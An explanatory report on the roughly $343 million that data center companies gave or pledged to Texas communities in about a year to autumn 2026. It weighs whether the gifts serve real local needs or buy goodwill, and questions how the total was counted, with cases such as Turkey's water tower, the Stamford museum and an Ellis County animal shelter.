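# Data Center Companies' Spending on Community Projects in Rural Texas

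## Why data centers and their money came to rural Texas

Over about a year ending in autumn 2026, data center companies donated or invested more than $343 million in community projects across Texas. Lozano Carver (2026) reported that total in *Data centers spend $340M to improve reputations in rural Texas*, an article for the nonprofit news organization Texas Tribune. The spending included $3 million for a new water tower in the town of Turkey, $400,000 for improvements to a museum in Stamford, and $10,000 for a barbecue in Medina County to thank first responders. Much of the money went to communities that had fought data center projects, and Lozano Carver describes it as an apparent effort to win the public over. The article also describes rural governments that are running short of money and have real uses for the gifts. To judge either reading, readers need to know why the companies chose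 these communities and how little power the communities had to turn them away.

### Data centers and the demand from AI

A data center is a building or campus of buildings full of computers that store and process data. Email, bank payments, streaming video and cloud files depend on data centers, as do the training and use of AI models. The computers run constantly and give off heat, so a data center needs a very large, steady supply of electricity and some means of cooling, often water. Some cooling systems evaporate a continuous supply of water, while closed-loop systems recirculate their initial fill for years. Ben Townsend, Google's head of infrastructure and sustainability, told The Texas Tribune that this first fill takes 1.5 to 2 million gallons per building. Some of the more water-efficient systems, however, use the most electricity.

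The company that builds a data center is often not the company that uses it. A developer buys the land, arranges power and water, puts up the buildings and often continues to own them. The tenant is the technology company that does its computing there. In Hood County, southwest of Fort Worth, a Florida-based developer has proposed a 2,100-acre campus without any public word on which company will run it. A county can therefore discuss roads, water and gifts with a developer before anyone outside the deal knows who the tenant will be.

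The internet could run on older, smaller data centers, but AI and cloud computing need far more capacity, and the largest technology companies are competing to build it. Goldman (2026) reports in *Two mayors, one $10 billion AI data center, and a growing divide* that these companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI infrastructure, and that analysts think the spending could pass $1 trillion over the next few years. But Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade association, said in early 2026 that cloud services still accounted for the vast majority of data centers under construction.

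In Texas the surge is easiest to see in requests to connect to the electric grid. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), the nonprofit that operates most of the state's grid, received 519 requests from large electricity users in the two years to May 2026, compared with 24 in the year before that, according to ERCOT records that Tribune reporters analyzed in *An unprecedented data center boom means new challenges for Texas* (The Gilmer Mirror, 2026). Together the projects could need about 439 gigawatts, about 90% of it for data centers. The total is roughly five times the grid's record demand. By August the estimate had grown to 474 gigawatts, according to *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause* (Walton, 2026). ERCOT does not expect developers to build everything they have requested, and some of the requests are speculative.

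The count of actual sites is more modest. In June 2026 Tribune reporters, using two commercial databases and their own research, found 335 existing data centers in Texas and at least 248 planned ones. By September they had found 14 more and put the total at 596 or more, according to an update in The Gilmer Mirror, *Find data centers near you in Texas with our search tools* (2026). The update does not separate planned from operating sites, so 248 remains the latest figure for planned projects alone. That figure could be too high, because the list may contain duplicates, or too low, because the state does not track data center development and the list certainly misses projects that nobody has disclosed.

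### Why companies choose Texas, and how rural the sites are

Developers come for cheap land, available power, fiber-optic lines and few local restrictions. Diorio also credits the state's workforce and the relative ease with which companies can build their own energy infrastructure there. Corbett (2026), in *Texas Is Becoming A Hotspot For AI Data Centers*, adds the cost of power and a lower risk of natural disasters. State and local tax breaks also attract developers, and the industry calls them crucial to its investment in Texas. The real estate firm JLL has projected that Texas could overtake Virginia as the world's largest data center market by 2030.

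The vast majority of the planned projects are in urban and suburban counties with more than 50,000 people. North Texas has 86 of the planned projects, Central Texas 56 and West Texas 45. Within these counties, developers now want to build more often on unincorporated land, which lies outside the limits of any city or town and has the county as its only local government. Nearly half of the planned data centers would stand on such land, compared with only 12% of existing ones. About 40 data centers now operate on unincorporated land in Texas, and the planned projects would add around 120.

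A site can thus be farmland and still lie in a fairly populous county. Hood County, which the Tribune's reporters call rural, has 62,000 residents, above the 50,000 line. The companies' money goes both to remote towns such as Turkey and to countryside on the edge of growing metropolitan areas. These places are more alike in legal status than in population. Experts told the Tribune that developers increasingly pick unincorporated land because it is easier to get a project built there.

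### Who can refuse a project

Texas cities have two strong tools for controlling data centers, zoning and utilities. Zoning sets the land uses allowed in each part of a city. If a data center does not fit its site's zoning, the developer has to ask the city for a change or an exception, which the city can refuse. Many cities also run their own water and electricity systems. Trey Wilson, a San Antonio land-use lawyer, told The Texas Tribune for a joint report with the Waco Bridge, a local newsroom, that a city utility cannot simply turn a customer away. But it can set conditions, and a city already struggling to meet demand may require a heavy user to bring its own water supply. San Marcos banned data centers citywide through its zoning code. In College Station, where the city owned the land a developer wanted, the council unanimously voted down the sale after more than 5,000 people signed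 a petition.

Counties have almost none of these powers. The governing body of a Texas county is the commissioners court, an elected board that does mainly administrative work despite its name. It has no zoning authority and typically runs no utilities, but it can restrict the use of county roads and issue permits for septic systems. Wilson believes that no city or county may reject a project merely because it is controversial, and that a developer rejected for that reason could sue for the loss of its property rights. Hill County passed a one-year moratorium on new data center construction but rescinded it after a developer filed a $100 million lawsuit.

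Developers have proposed eight data centers in Hood County on more than 7,600 acres, or about 12 square miles. The largest is the 2,100-acre Comanche Circle campus. Together with two smaller projects from the same developer, it could draw up to 3 gigawatts, enough for about 3 million homes. Residents have packed county meetings to oppose the plans, and the commissioners tried twice to pass a moratorium. Both attempts failed after a state lawmaker warned that the county was exceeding its authority. The commissioners also rejected one project's concept plan because it lacked basic information, such as where the water would come from, and postponed a vote on another. According to San Angelo LIVE!'s *8 Data Centers Could Transform Small Texas County* (2026), developers had sued the county twice by June. Kevin Andrews, one of the commissioners, said that voters had elected him to represent their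 opinion but that he also had to follow the law.

County officials can have trouble establishing even the facts of a project. According to the minutes of a local water district meeting, the Comanche Circle developer asked for 95 million gallons to flush and fill the system over a seven-year buildout, and 150,000 gallons a day after that. He later told the Tribune that the number given to the district was wrong, and that his three data centers together would use less than 50,000 gallons of groundwater a day. The commissioners have no power of their own over the land that would let them insist on a firm answer.

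A county's only remaining leverage is financial. Commissioners decide whether to grant a tax abatement, an agreement not to collect part of the property tax on a project for a set number of years. Jeff Snowden, whose consulting firm specializes in negotiating abatements, said he knew of no data center project that had gone ahead without one. If that holds generally, a county could stop a project by withholding the abatement. Snowden's experience may not be representative, though, because developers who never seek an abatement have no reason to deal with a firm like his. Counties more commonly bargain. Officials who believe they cannot refuse a data center have good reason to ask what the company will pay for, and the company has good reason to offer something if it needs an abatement and goodwill.

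City limits also determine who gets to bargain. Near Waco, a new developer called Infrakey bought 520 acres of unincorporated farmland for a proposed $10 billion campus. The land lies beside Ross, a farming town of 200 people with no taxing authority and no police, fire or sewer service. Lacy Lakeview, a suburb of about 7,500 people seven miles to the south, is moving to annex the site, and the project could bring the suburb up to $50 million a year in taxes. The agreement Lacy Lakeview approved with Infrakey in December 2025 is nonbinding. If the annexation goes through, the suburb will collect the revenue, while some Ross residents will have the campus at their property line and no vote on it. Goldman reports that the mayors of Ross and Lacy Lakeview are on opposite sides of the dispute.

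### Why small towns are short of money

Local governments in Texas pay for most of their infrastructure with taxes, and small towns have little property to tax. Suzanne Bellsnyder, who edits and publishes two newspapers in the Panhandle, told Lozano Carver that rural communities are "living in the margin" and that data centers are an opportunity for them. Lozano Carver writes that mostly rural areas face a "fiscal cliff" caused by property tax cuts, inflation and economic uncertainty. Cities across the state, including larger ones, also have tight budgets or deficits, and state law limits how much more revenue they can raise.

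The main limit comes from Senate Bill 2, which the legislature passed in 2019. A city or county now generally needs voters' approval before its operating revenue from existing property can grow by more than 3.5% in a year, although cities of under 30,000 people have some extra room. When costs rise faster than that, the local government has to cut something or hold an election. Newly built property does not count toward the limit in its first year, so a large construction project is one of the few ways a town can expand its budget quickly without asking existing taxpayers for more. A data center is about the most valuable building a small town is likely to attract.

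Expected revenue varies widely from place to place. Infrakey estimates that its project would bring Lacy Lakeview $50 million a year, or roughly $7,000 per resident. Mayor Charles Wilson has called a tax base of that size a "paradigm-changer" and defends the project as the answer to years of underfunded streets and city services. In Bosque County, which has 19,000 residents, officials expect a CyrusOne data center under construction to bring in $70 million over three decades, which is about $2.3 million a year, or $120 per resident. Neither source is neutral, since Infrakey is seeking approval and Bosque County has already granted an abatement.

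Data centers also appeal to towns because they bring jobs, but few of those jobs are permanent. Building the Stargate data center in Abilene took about 1,500 workers, according to the trade publication ConstructConnect News, but running the finished site would take around 100. A data center can qualify for the state's sales tax exemption by creating as few as 20 jobs. Any lasting benefits to a town would have to come mainly from tax revenue and whatever the company agrees to pay for directly.

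Unlike taxes, direct gifts can go to places with no right to tax the site, and they can arrive before a project is finished. The recipients include a hospital in the Haskell area, water infrastructure in Temple and Turkey's water tower, which gives some idea of what local budgets don't cover. The list is an imperfect guide to need, since the companies choose what to fund and may prefer projects that people will notice. Oil and gas companies in West Texas have long made similar gifts, donating to fire and police stations and holding back-to-school backpack drives, according to *Data Centers Spend $340M on Community Projects in Texas to Improve Image* (2026), San Angelo LIVE!'s version of the Tribune's report.

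### The objections and the governor's pause

Residents object first to data centers' use of water and power. Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin estimate that data centers could account for 3% to 9% of the state's water use by 2040, up from less than 1% today; manufacturing now takes about 7%. Opponents also fear higher electric bills, a less reliable grid, constant noise, and pollution from on-site gas-fired power plants and backup generators. Some object to the loss of land. One Hood County couple could see 2,100 acres of warehouse-like buildings go up about 600 yards from their garden, and the state's agriculture commissioner, Sid Miller, has called the spread of data centers onto farmland a threat to the food supply. Secrecy makes these concerns harder to settle. Companies can have local officials sign nondisclosure agreements, as Tribune reporters explain in The Gilmer Mirror's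 *Here's how to find information about data centers in Texas* (2026). When the state's Public Utility Commission surveyed data center and cryptocurrency mining operators about their water use in the spring of 2026, fewer than a third replied, and the commission could not fine the rest.

By the summer of 2026 this opposition had reached Governor Greg Abbott. In November 2025 he had wanted Texas to become an "epicenter" of AI development, but in June 2026 he directed regulators to make data centers pay the full cost of the electric infrastructure that serves them and recommended repealing their sales tax exemption. On August 3 he halted new data center connections to the grid until ERCOT had completed an audit of the proposed projects. On September 21, six weeks before an election, he told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centers. Cobler (2026) reports in *Texas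 pauses environmental permit approval for data centers* that the audits cover each project's electricity and water use, owners, tax breaks and effects on the local community.

The pause is broad, but many projects fall outside the August order, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026). ERCOT officials first expected to audit 250 to 300 projects, most of them data centers, with a combined future demand of 200 gigawatts, according to ABC13 Houston's *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers* (2026). In August, Walton (2026) reported in *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December* that ERCOT hoped to finish by December. By mid-September, it planned to survey more than 400 data centers, according to Weber's *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (2026). For most of the year in which companies were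 paying for water towers and museum repairs, the governor supported them, and the resistance they had to overcome was local.

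## How the $343 million was counted

The Tribune reached its total of $343 million by reviewing news releases and public meeting agendas and interviewing local officials. Lozano Carver describes the count as the first of its kind for Texas and says it is probably too low because companies do not make every donation public. That reason is sound, but other features of the count could make the figure too high, at least as a measure of money that communities have already received.

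### What each kind of record can show

Companies publish news releases to publicize their giving. The releases tend to state a program's full value, even if the money will be spent over many years, and they usually come out before most of the spending. Public agendas are better evidence of a company's dealings with a city, county or school district. Texas law lets local governments negotiate economic development deals in private, but they have to put those deals on a public agenda and vote on them in public, as Goldenstein and Foxhall (2026) explain in *While data centers boom in Texas, their plans stay shrouded in secrecy*. Agendas are little help with gifts to private groups, such as the money Google gave for a pregnancy center in the Haskell area, because a private charity does not have to hold a public vote before accepting a donation. Interviews with officials can fill some of these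 gaps if the officials know about the gift and are free to discuss it.

The Tribune's count probably missed many small gifts, so the true number of gifts could be far higher without adding much to the total. A company that gives a town tens of millions of dollars has good reason to announce it, and the town's governing body would normally have to vote on the arrangement. A few hundred dollars for a school fundraiser may not appear in any public record.

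### Gifts, contracts and promises

The Tribune says companies have "donated or invested" the money. A donation is money or goods given without legally requiring anything from the recipient in return. "Invested" is looser. It could cover a payment that a company owes a city under a contract, perhaps in return for water service or a tax abatement, or a water main that serves the company's own site as well as the town. Residents may benefit just as much from a contract payment as from a gift, but it would be misleading to call the payment generosity, because the company gets something in return.

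The largest single sum that Lozano Carver names near the start of the article is $38 million from Rowan Digital Infrastructure, a data center developer, for water infrastructure in the city of Temple. She writes that Rowan "is giving" the money, which suggests that at least some of it has yet to arrive. The phrase doesn't make clear whether the money is a gift or something Rowan must pay under an agreement.

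The water tower in Turkey is a clearer example of a promise counted alongside payments. Lozano Carver lists the $3 million tower among the public investments that companies "have paid for" in the past year. But the news release from QTS, the company behind the project, which builds and operates data centers, refers to "plans" to replace the town's aging tower in partnership with the city. QTS announced those plans about a month before the Tribune published its total. It may have transferred some money by then, but a town is unlikely to have planned, built and paid for a water tower in a month.

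Recurring programs also complicate the count. Some companies have set up what Lozano Carver calls community action grants, which pay for repeated investments in the places where the companies are building. A count could include one year of such a program or its whole expected value, which could be ten times as large. Other companies have given lump sums to state funds as well as local ones, and it is hard to say which community has received the money that goes to the state.

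### Rural Texas or all of Texas

The Tribune's headline refers to $340 million in "rural Texas projects", but according to the article's text, companies donated or invested the money "across the Lone Star state". San Angelo LIVE! reprinted the article under a headline about community projects in Texas, without the word "rural". The summary attached to KRGV's reprint, *Data centers pump $340M into rural Texas projects* (2026), places the full $343 million "across rural Texas", which the article's text does not support.

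The total depends on whether places like Temple count as rural. Temple had more than 80,000 residents at the 2020 census, and few people would call a city of that size rural. Rowan's $38 million there is about 11% of the total, so excluding it would leave no more than about $305 million for the rest of the state. Any gifts Google made around its data centers in Ellis County, just south of Dallas, would raise the same problem, because the county had more than 190,000 residents in 2020. Only part of the money in Google's statewide water fund is likely to reach small towns.

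Most planned data centers are in urban and suburban counties, so a statewide count probably includes a good deal of spending outside rural areas. In a later example, QTS announced nearly $300,000 on November 18, 2026, to plant or give away 5,000 trees across North Texas, with the Dallas suburb of Irving as a partner. An updated statewide total would include that money, though most or all of it would not count as rural spending.

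### The known items

The table below lists the identifiable gifts and pledges. It includes the QTS water pledge because of its size, although that pledge may not be part of the Tribune's total.

| Company | Place and purpose | Amount | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QTS | Texas water projects | $250 million over ten years | Late summer 2026 | Pledged; unclear whether the $343 million includes it |
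| QTS | Turkey, water tower | $3 million | Late summer 2026 | Described as paid for by Lozano Carver and as planned by QTS; part of the QTS water pledge |
| Rowan Digital Infrastructure | Temple, water infrastructure | $38 million | Year to October 2026 | Under way; gift or contract payment unclear |
| Rowan Digital Infrastructure | Small towns near Temple, school STEM centers | Unclear | Year to October 2026 | Under way |
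| Google | Haskell area, hospital, pregnancy center and other causes | "Millions" | Year to October 2026 | Donated |
| Google | Statewide, Texas Water Impact Fund | Multimillion-dollar | June 2026 | Fund announced; amount paid out unclear |
| Unclear | Stamford, museum improvements | $400,000 | Year to October 2026 | Described as paid |
| Unclear | Medina County, barbecue for first responders | $10,000 | Year to October 2026 | Described as paid |

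Google broke ground in Haskell County in November 2025, so the year the Tribune examined covers about the first ten months of construction there. The company launched its water fund in June 2026, when residents were already worried about data centers' water use. *Data centers in Texas* (Koski, 2026) presents the fund as a way to help Google build more data centers in the state.

The items with exact amounts, excluding the QTS water pledge, total about $41.4 million, or 12% of the $343 million. Rowan's money for Temple makes up $38 million of that. The museum and the barbecue, which total $410,000, are the only two items that Lozano Carver describes as paid and nobody has described as plans. Google's donations in the Haskell area would add millions of dollars to that amount. The rest of the $343 million may well be real, but the named examples do not show how much of it communities had received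 by October.

Some promises cannot be included in any total because they have no dollar amount. QTS and its partner Lancium plan a data center campus in Hall County, where Turkey is located. According to BIC Magazine, a trade publication, they have promised "direct support" for local priorities including water infrastructure, schools and first responders. The tower would be part of that support. The same announcement also lists new tax revenue as a benefit of the campus. A count of community spending should exclude ordinary taxes, since a company would owe them whether or not it sought local goodwill.

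### How much depends on one pledge

The largest uncertainty is whether the Tribune counted QTS's pledge of $250 million over ten years. Including it would greatly change what the total means.

If the total includes the whole pledge, QTS accounts for about 73% of it, and all other gifts and investments in Texas come to about $93 million. Rowan's payment to Temple would make up about 41% of that remainder. Most of the $343 million would be money that one company intended to spend by the mid-2030s, so the figure would not represent a year's spending. If QTS spread the money evenly, counting only one year of the pledge, or $25 million, would reduce the total to about $118 million.

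If the Tribune left the pledge out, companies have given or promised close to $590 million in total. (The pledge and the Tribune's $343 million add up to $593 million, but both include the $3 million water tower.) The Tribune's total would then be a much better guide to recent spending, although it could still include smaller promises of the same kind.

There is some evidence for each possibility, but the known amounts fit more easily if the total includes the pledge. Including it leaves about $55 million for Google's donations, its water fund and all the gifts that the table does not list. Excluding it leaves about $302 million, or nearly eight more payments the size of Rowan's. A handful of very large gifts could account for that, but they would have been more striking examples to open the article with than a museum and a barbecue.

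Lozano Carver's description of where the money went suggests otherwise. She writes that much of it "has gone to" the communities that fought data centers, which could hardly be true if nearly three-quarters of the total were a month-old pledge that QTS had barely begun to spend. Her wording may be loose, as it seems to be for the water tower. The arithmetic is slightly more persuasive but doesn't settle the question, so anyone who cites $343 million as money already spent risks being wrong.

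### How secrecy gets in the way

Counting the companies' gifts requires knowing which companies are active and where. The advocacy organization Public Citizen, which works with local opponents of data centers, warns in its *Texas Data Center Policy Guide* that no single source in Texas lists proposed projects. It advises residents to watch property sales, local government meetings and regulators' records. After Mason McCallister, a realtor in the North Texas community of Bells, saw survey markers near his home, he searched property records, questioned his neighbors and found a permit for a power plant. After months of work, he drove 100 miles to a town hall about a different project, where the developer's chief executive confirmed that the company was exploring a data center near Bells.

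Nondisclosure agreements affect the Tribune's third source, interviews with officials. In 2025, Hood County commissioners approved a letter supporting a property tax waiver for a company whose name they did not know. Goldenstein and Foxhall found in the meeting minutes that a Granbury economic development official had told the commissioners she could not answer their questions because of a nondisclosure agreement. The commissioners unanimously withdrew the letter in January 2026 after a public outcry. An official bound by such an agreement may also be unable to discuss a gift that a company has offered during negotiations.

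Shell companies make it harder to connect the records that do exist. Meta negotiated tax abatements worth millions of dollars for its data centers in Fort Worth and El Paso under the names Winner, LLC and Wurldwide, LLC. Both are registered in Delaware, which does not require companies to disclose their owners. A reporter who searched meeting agendas for "Meta" would have missed the abatements. If a company made a gift through a shell company and later announced it under its own name, a reporter could also count the gift twice.

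The industry argues that this secrecy is ordinary. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition calls nondisclosure agreements "very common practice in economic development", especially while a company is still choosing a site, and says details of cooling and electricity use can reveal a company's competitive advantage. Brandon Shelby, a lawyer who often advises cities, says officials need to negotiate in private to get the best deal for taxpayers. Tracy Hester, an environmental law professor at the University of Houston, does not think data centers are more secretive than other major private industries. He thinks people have noticed because of the speed and scale of construction. The practice may be changing, since Microsoft said in spring 2026 that it would stop using nondisclosure agreements.

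These arguments apply best before a company commits to a site. They are weaker reasons to hide a donation, which reveals nothing about cooling technology. Companies probably conceal their projects more often than their gifts. Crusoe, the developer of the large Abilene data center, told state grid officials that local outreach typically begins after it has secured land, selected contractors and begun financing. A company that wants goodwill has to put its name on the gift eventually. Secrecy therefore probably hides what a company received in return, or what it offered in failed negotiations, more than it hides the gift itself.

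The rural part of the count is probably the least complete. The Texas Tribune explained in August 2026 that the information available about a project depends partly on whether the company seeks tax breaks. If a developer building on unincorporated land does not ask for an abatement, the county may have few occasions to put the project on an agenda. Tanner Crutcher, who heads the commissioners court in rural Delta County, says counties should not have to offer tax abatements to get basic facts.

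### What a better count would need

The Tribune's later work suggests that written agreements are a better starting point. In *Texas local governments giving up more than $1 billion to data centers*, Cobler and Keemahill (2026) examined 53 local tax agreements covering 34 data centers. They found that the agreements guaranteed a total of 465 jobs and that roughly half had no job requirement. An agreement sets out what each side owes, so a reporter can separate what a company has guaranteed from what it has only said it hopes to do. The same approach would work for any community spending that a city or county has written into a contract.

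Counting voluntary gifts would require other records. The accounts of towns, school districts and public hospitals should show when money arrived and how much. If a company gives through a private foundation, federal law requires the foundation to list its grants in a public tax return. A company that gives directly does not have to publish such a list, so a reporter would depend on the donor or the recipient to volunteer information about direct gifts to private charities.

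Many companies might not respond if asked to report their own giving. State law already requires data centers to answer the Texas Water Development Board's water-use survey, yet fewer than a fifth of 341 data centers responded in 2025, according to records that Goldenstein and Foxhall cite. The Texas Tribune's *Data Centers in Texas* page later put the share at under 30%. Governor Abbott's audit has more force because he told regulators to deny proposals that lack certain details, including the company's efforts to reduce the impact on local communities, which could cover some community spending. Abbott's office has not answered the Tribune's questions about whether the public will be able to see what companies submit.

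Texas candidates have to report their contributors, so the Tribune could trace political donations to their sources. It found that Abbott had received $9 million from donors connected to data centers. Roughly $4.9 million of that came from people and groups who develop, own or operate the centers, and the rest came from donors with only indirect ties to the industry.

No comparable rule covers gifts to towns. If one did, the entry for Turkey's water tower would list QTS, the city, the $3 million promised, the amount paid so far and the date of each payment. It would also state whether the city could demand the rest and whether the tower counted toward the $250 million pledge. With such entries for every gift, a reader could add up the money that had reached small towns, leaving out gifts to Temple and money promised for the next decade.

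## Gifts to hospitals, schools, museums and emergency services

In December 2025 a representative of CyrusOne, which had a data center under construction in Bosque County, presented the Freestone County commissioners with a letter about a $1.2 million donation for public safety, which they accepted. These details come from Citizen Portal's *CyrusOne pledges $1.2 million to Freestone County for public safety* (2025), an AI-written summary of the meeting that may contain errors. Even a perfect record of the meeting would begin after someone had suggested public safety as the cause, settled on a sum and persuaded the company to pay it.

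### How a company makes a gift

Companies rarely explain who approves their local gifts, but their announcements suggest that public affairs staff are involved. When Google gave money to seven charities in Ellis County, its spokesperson was Kate Franko, whom the Ellis County Press identifies as a regional head of data center public affairs. Andrew Hart, who has the same title, promised to invest in "local priorities" when Google announced a data center in the Panhandle, according to Informed Infrastructure's *Google and Intersect Deepen Texas Roots* (2026). Public affairs staff handle a company's relations with officials and residents, so they have more reason than a charitable foundation with no stake in the site to consider where the company wants to build and whose goodwill it needs. The announcements don't show who signs off on the money, and the largest gifts probably need approval from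 more senior executives.

The commissioners court accepts gifts for a county, the school board for a school district, and the trustees for a public hospital district. All of them meet in public. Gifts to a public body are legally distinct from gifts to its officials, which bribery law restricts.

Citizen Portal describes CyrusOne's $1.2 million as both a pledge and a donation, so the commissioners may have voted to accept money that had not yet been paid and would arrive later or in installments. Donors are usually not involved after they pay. A recipient that is given a building has to insure it, repair it and pay the people who work in it.

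### Google's gifts around Haskell and Stamford

Google has given millions of dollars to the Haskell area for its hospital, a pregnancy center and other causes. On November 14, 2025, it announced new data center campuses in Haskell County and in Armstrong County, in the Panhandle, as part of a $40 billion investment in Texas through 2027 (Google, 2025). Informed Infrastructure reported in June 2026 that construction had only recently begun on one data center in Haskell County, next to a solar and battery plant. But Google had been publicly committed to the county for most of the year that the Tribune examined. The gifts probably did little to get the project approved, unless Google had promised them earlier. They could still make residents more patient with years of construction and more willing to accept an expansion.

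The hospital serves everyone in the area, including construction workers. Pregnancy centers are charities, often religious, that typically offer counseling and baby supplies and encourage women not to have abortions. They are an unusual cause for a global technology company and don't resemble the energy and computing programs that Google funds across the state. Somebody in Haskell probably suggested the gift, and Google may have made it to meet a local request, to please a conservative county, or both.

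The museum in Stamford, a town of about 3,000 people on the border of Haskell and Jones counties, received $400,000 for improvements, or more than $130 per resident. This is probably the Museum of the West Texas Frontier, which also serves as a visitor center and appears on the City of Stamford's *Community Services* page. Google is the most likely donor because it has two sites under construction in Haskell County and already sponsors an event in Stamford, but another company could have paid.

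The museum displays old ranching equipment. It also gives free history lessons, led by a certified teacher, to rural schools with many low-income students, according to the Texas Historical Foundation's *THF Grant Presentation* (2026). The museum is also organizing and digitizing more than 5,000 artifacts, photographs and documents, some of them from towns that no longer exist, according to the project description in *Museum of the West Texas Frontier*, from the Institute of Museum and Library Services (IMLS), a federal agency that funds museums. So the museum had useful work under way and could find other supporters.

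Stamford was more worried about its water and infrastructure than about the museum's needs. In June 2026 the town was trying to work out how the data centers would affect them, Dennehy (2026) reported for the local television station KTXS. Mayor James Decker said that "you'd have to be nervous" about a change of that size, but that the town remained "cautiously hopeful". A better museum could bring in visitors and help schools, but it would not improve Stamford's pipes or roads.

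Google has also become the title sponsor of Stamford's rodeo, which dates from 1930. Under a multi-year agreement, it is now called the "Texas Cowboy Reunion powered by Google". The Texas Cowboy Reunion says the money will help with marketing, outreach and improvements for contestants and fans. The sponsorship isn't strictly a donation, because Google gets its name on the town's best-known event in return. The rodeo and the historical museum are both sources of local pride, so supporting them is a very good way for a company to win goodwill in Stamford.

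### An animal shelter and a technical college

Compass Datacenters, a developer, has donated $15 million for a new animal shelter in Ellis County. Escamilla-Wendell (2026), in *Data center developer donates millions for Ellis County animal shelter, college*, reports that the gift came after the SPCA, an animal welfare charity, decided to end its contract with the county. Compass's chief executive called the need "immediate". County officials approved the gift in June 2026, when Compass was also planning a new project in Red Oak, a city in the county.

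The case supports both readings of the companies' spending. The county had a real problem, and $15 million is a lot of money for a shelter, almost $80 for each person who lived in the county in 2020. But Compass offered the money when it wanted to build and opposition to data centers was growing. The county commissioners who accepted the gift have no zoning power, but they could grant Compass a tax abatement if it asked for one.

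Compass is also supporting Texas State Technical College, where a 40,000-square-foot building will provide hands-on training for technical jobs. The college's graduates already work for CBRE, Schneider Electric, Siemens and Salute, which supply equipment or services to data centers. The training benefits both students and Compass, which needs technicians to build and run its sites. The shelter offers the company no comparable business benefit apart from goodwill, so its use is closer to pure charity, though its timing is not.

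### Yearly grants and statewide funds

The "community action grants" that Lozano Carver mentions have the same name as a program that Meta runs around its data centers. In Texas, Meta awards its grants in Bell County, where it has a data center in Temple. The Temple Chamber of Commerce's *2026 Temple Data Center Community Action Grants Recipients* (2026) lists three elementary schools in the Belton school district, Temple College, a community clinic and several other nonprofit organizations. Meta requires recipients to use the money to benefit the community through technology or to improve education in science, technology and related subjects. Local organizations apply, and Meta chooses among them every year.

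Google has a similar program for "eligible organizations" near its data centers. In Ellis County, where it was already operating data centers in Midlothian and building a campus in Red Oak, its seven grants totaled just over $125,000, an average of about $18,000 each. Common Ground Ministries planned to buy tablets for children about to enter fifth grade, and a senior center planned to replace furniture for its 300 members. Other grants funded help for former foster children, support for veterans with post-traumatic stress, and training in recognizing and treating opioid overdoses. Together, the grants equaled less than 1% of Compass's gift for the shelter, but they supported groups that a single large project would not have.

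Google's $30 million Energy Impact Fund is statewide, so it is less closely tied to any one site. Google announced it on the same day it announced the Haskell campuses. HPPR (2025), a public radio network on the High Plains, reported that the money would go to local organizations and community partners that work on energy affordability. By June 2026 Google had chosen the first recipients, whose programs help people with energy costs, train energy workers, and seal and insulate homes and public schools to reduce their need for heating and cooling. The fund addresses the common complaint that data centers will raise electric bills, although $30 million is less than 0.1% of Google's planned investment in the state.

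If the Tribune's total includes QTS's whole $250 million pledge, only about $55 million is left for most other gifts. Compass's shelter, the Energy Impact Fund and Google's $10 million water fund would account for all of that, leaving nothing for Google's gifts around Haskell. The Tribune must therefore have left out at least part of the QTS pledge or some of these other commitments, which weakens the case that the total includes the full $250 million.

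### Who chooses the cause

The shelter in Ellis County is the clearest case of a company responding to an existing need. By contrast, companies design some gifts around their own interests. When Google announced its Texas expansion, it also committed $7 million in grants for AI projects in health care, energy and education, according to Energy Capital HTX's *The future of data*. Some of those projects may be excellent, but AI is unlikely to be a small hospital's most urgent need.

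Rowan Digital Infrastructure is paying for STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) centers at schools in small towns near Temple. Meta favors the same subjects in its grants, and Google supported them with one grant in Ellis County. Intersect, an energy developer that Google bought in March 2026, has supported career and technical education in the Pampa schools, along with a local science and literacy center and the youth organization 4-H. Intersect had been active around Pampa since 2022 when it and Google announced a data center there in June 2026.

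Companies probably prefer to fund technical education, and schools ask for what they expect to get. Schools may well want STEM programs, which can lead to good jobs, but it is unlikely that so many independently decided this was what they lacked most. A district that needs a new roof or a bus driver will probably apply for a robotics lab if that is what the donor supports. The lab is still useful, but the gift is then a poor guide to what the district would have bought with the same amount in tax revenue.

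Residents of Saline, Michigan, have argued openly about this. On June 1, 2026, the team behind a data center in neighboring Saline Township pledged $10 million for swimming and childcare facilities at the city's recreation center. *Want an animal shelter?* (Hoplamazian, 2026) describes the planned work, which includes new tile for the pool deck, a waterfall and a lazy river. Residents questioned the process, the location of the gift and the need for it (The Sun Times News, 2026). The city would own the improved pool even though the data center would be in the township. This is less of a problem with Google's gifts around Haskell because much of the money is going to the area where Google is building. In Texas, the problem is more likely to arise when a company builds on unincorporated land and gives to the nearest city, which may have a well-known institution to support when the site's immediate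 neighbors do not.

In the cases above, the company usually either proposed the cause or set the terms on which others could apply. An elected board could instead rank local needs in public before a company made an offer, though residents of Ellis County might still disagree about whether dogs or ambulances should come first.

### One-time gifts and yearly costs

A company can pay for a building once and put its name on it, but few donors want to pay salaries indefinitely. A small local government may find salaries harder to cover than buildings.

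The gift pays for building the Ellis County shelter, but taxpayers will have to cover staff, food, medicine and veterinary care for as long as it stays open. The county would have faced much of that cost anyway, since it needed somewhere to keep stray animals. It also has to replace the SPCA as operator, either by running the shelter itself or by paying another organization to do so. A $15 million endowment that paid out 4% a year would give the county $600,000 annually for operating costs, but no new shelter.

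CyrusOne's $1.2 million gift to Freestone County could employ three deputies or paramedics for five years, if each cost $80,000 a year in pay and benefits. The county would then have to find $240,000 a year to keep them, which would be hard under the state's limit on revenue growth. A fire truck or a set of radios would be a safer use of the money, even if the county needed staff more than equipment.

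Construction can also increase the need for emergency services. For its Panhandle project, Google is setting up an 800-acre residential site for up to 3,500 workers in Wheeler County, which has only about 5,000 residents. Google says the site will have its own utilities and transportation to limit the strain on local infrastructure. Even so, that many workers will sometimes need an ambulance or a sheriff's deputy. A donation for public safety there may partly repay a cost the company created. The $10,000 barbecue for first responders in Medina County, by contrast, was a thank-you that left the county with no bills and no extra capacity.

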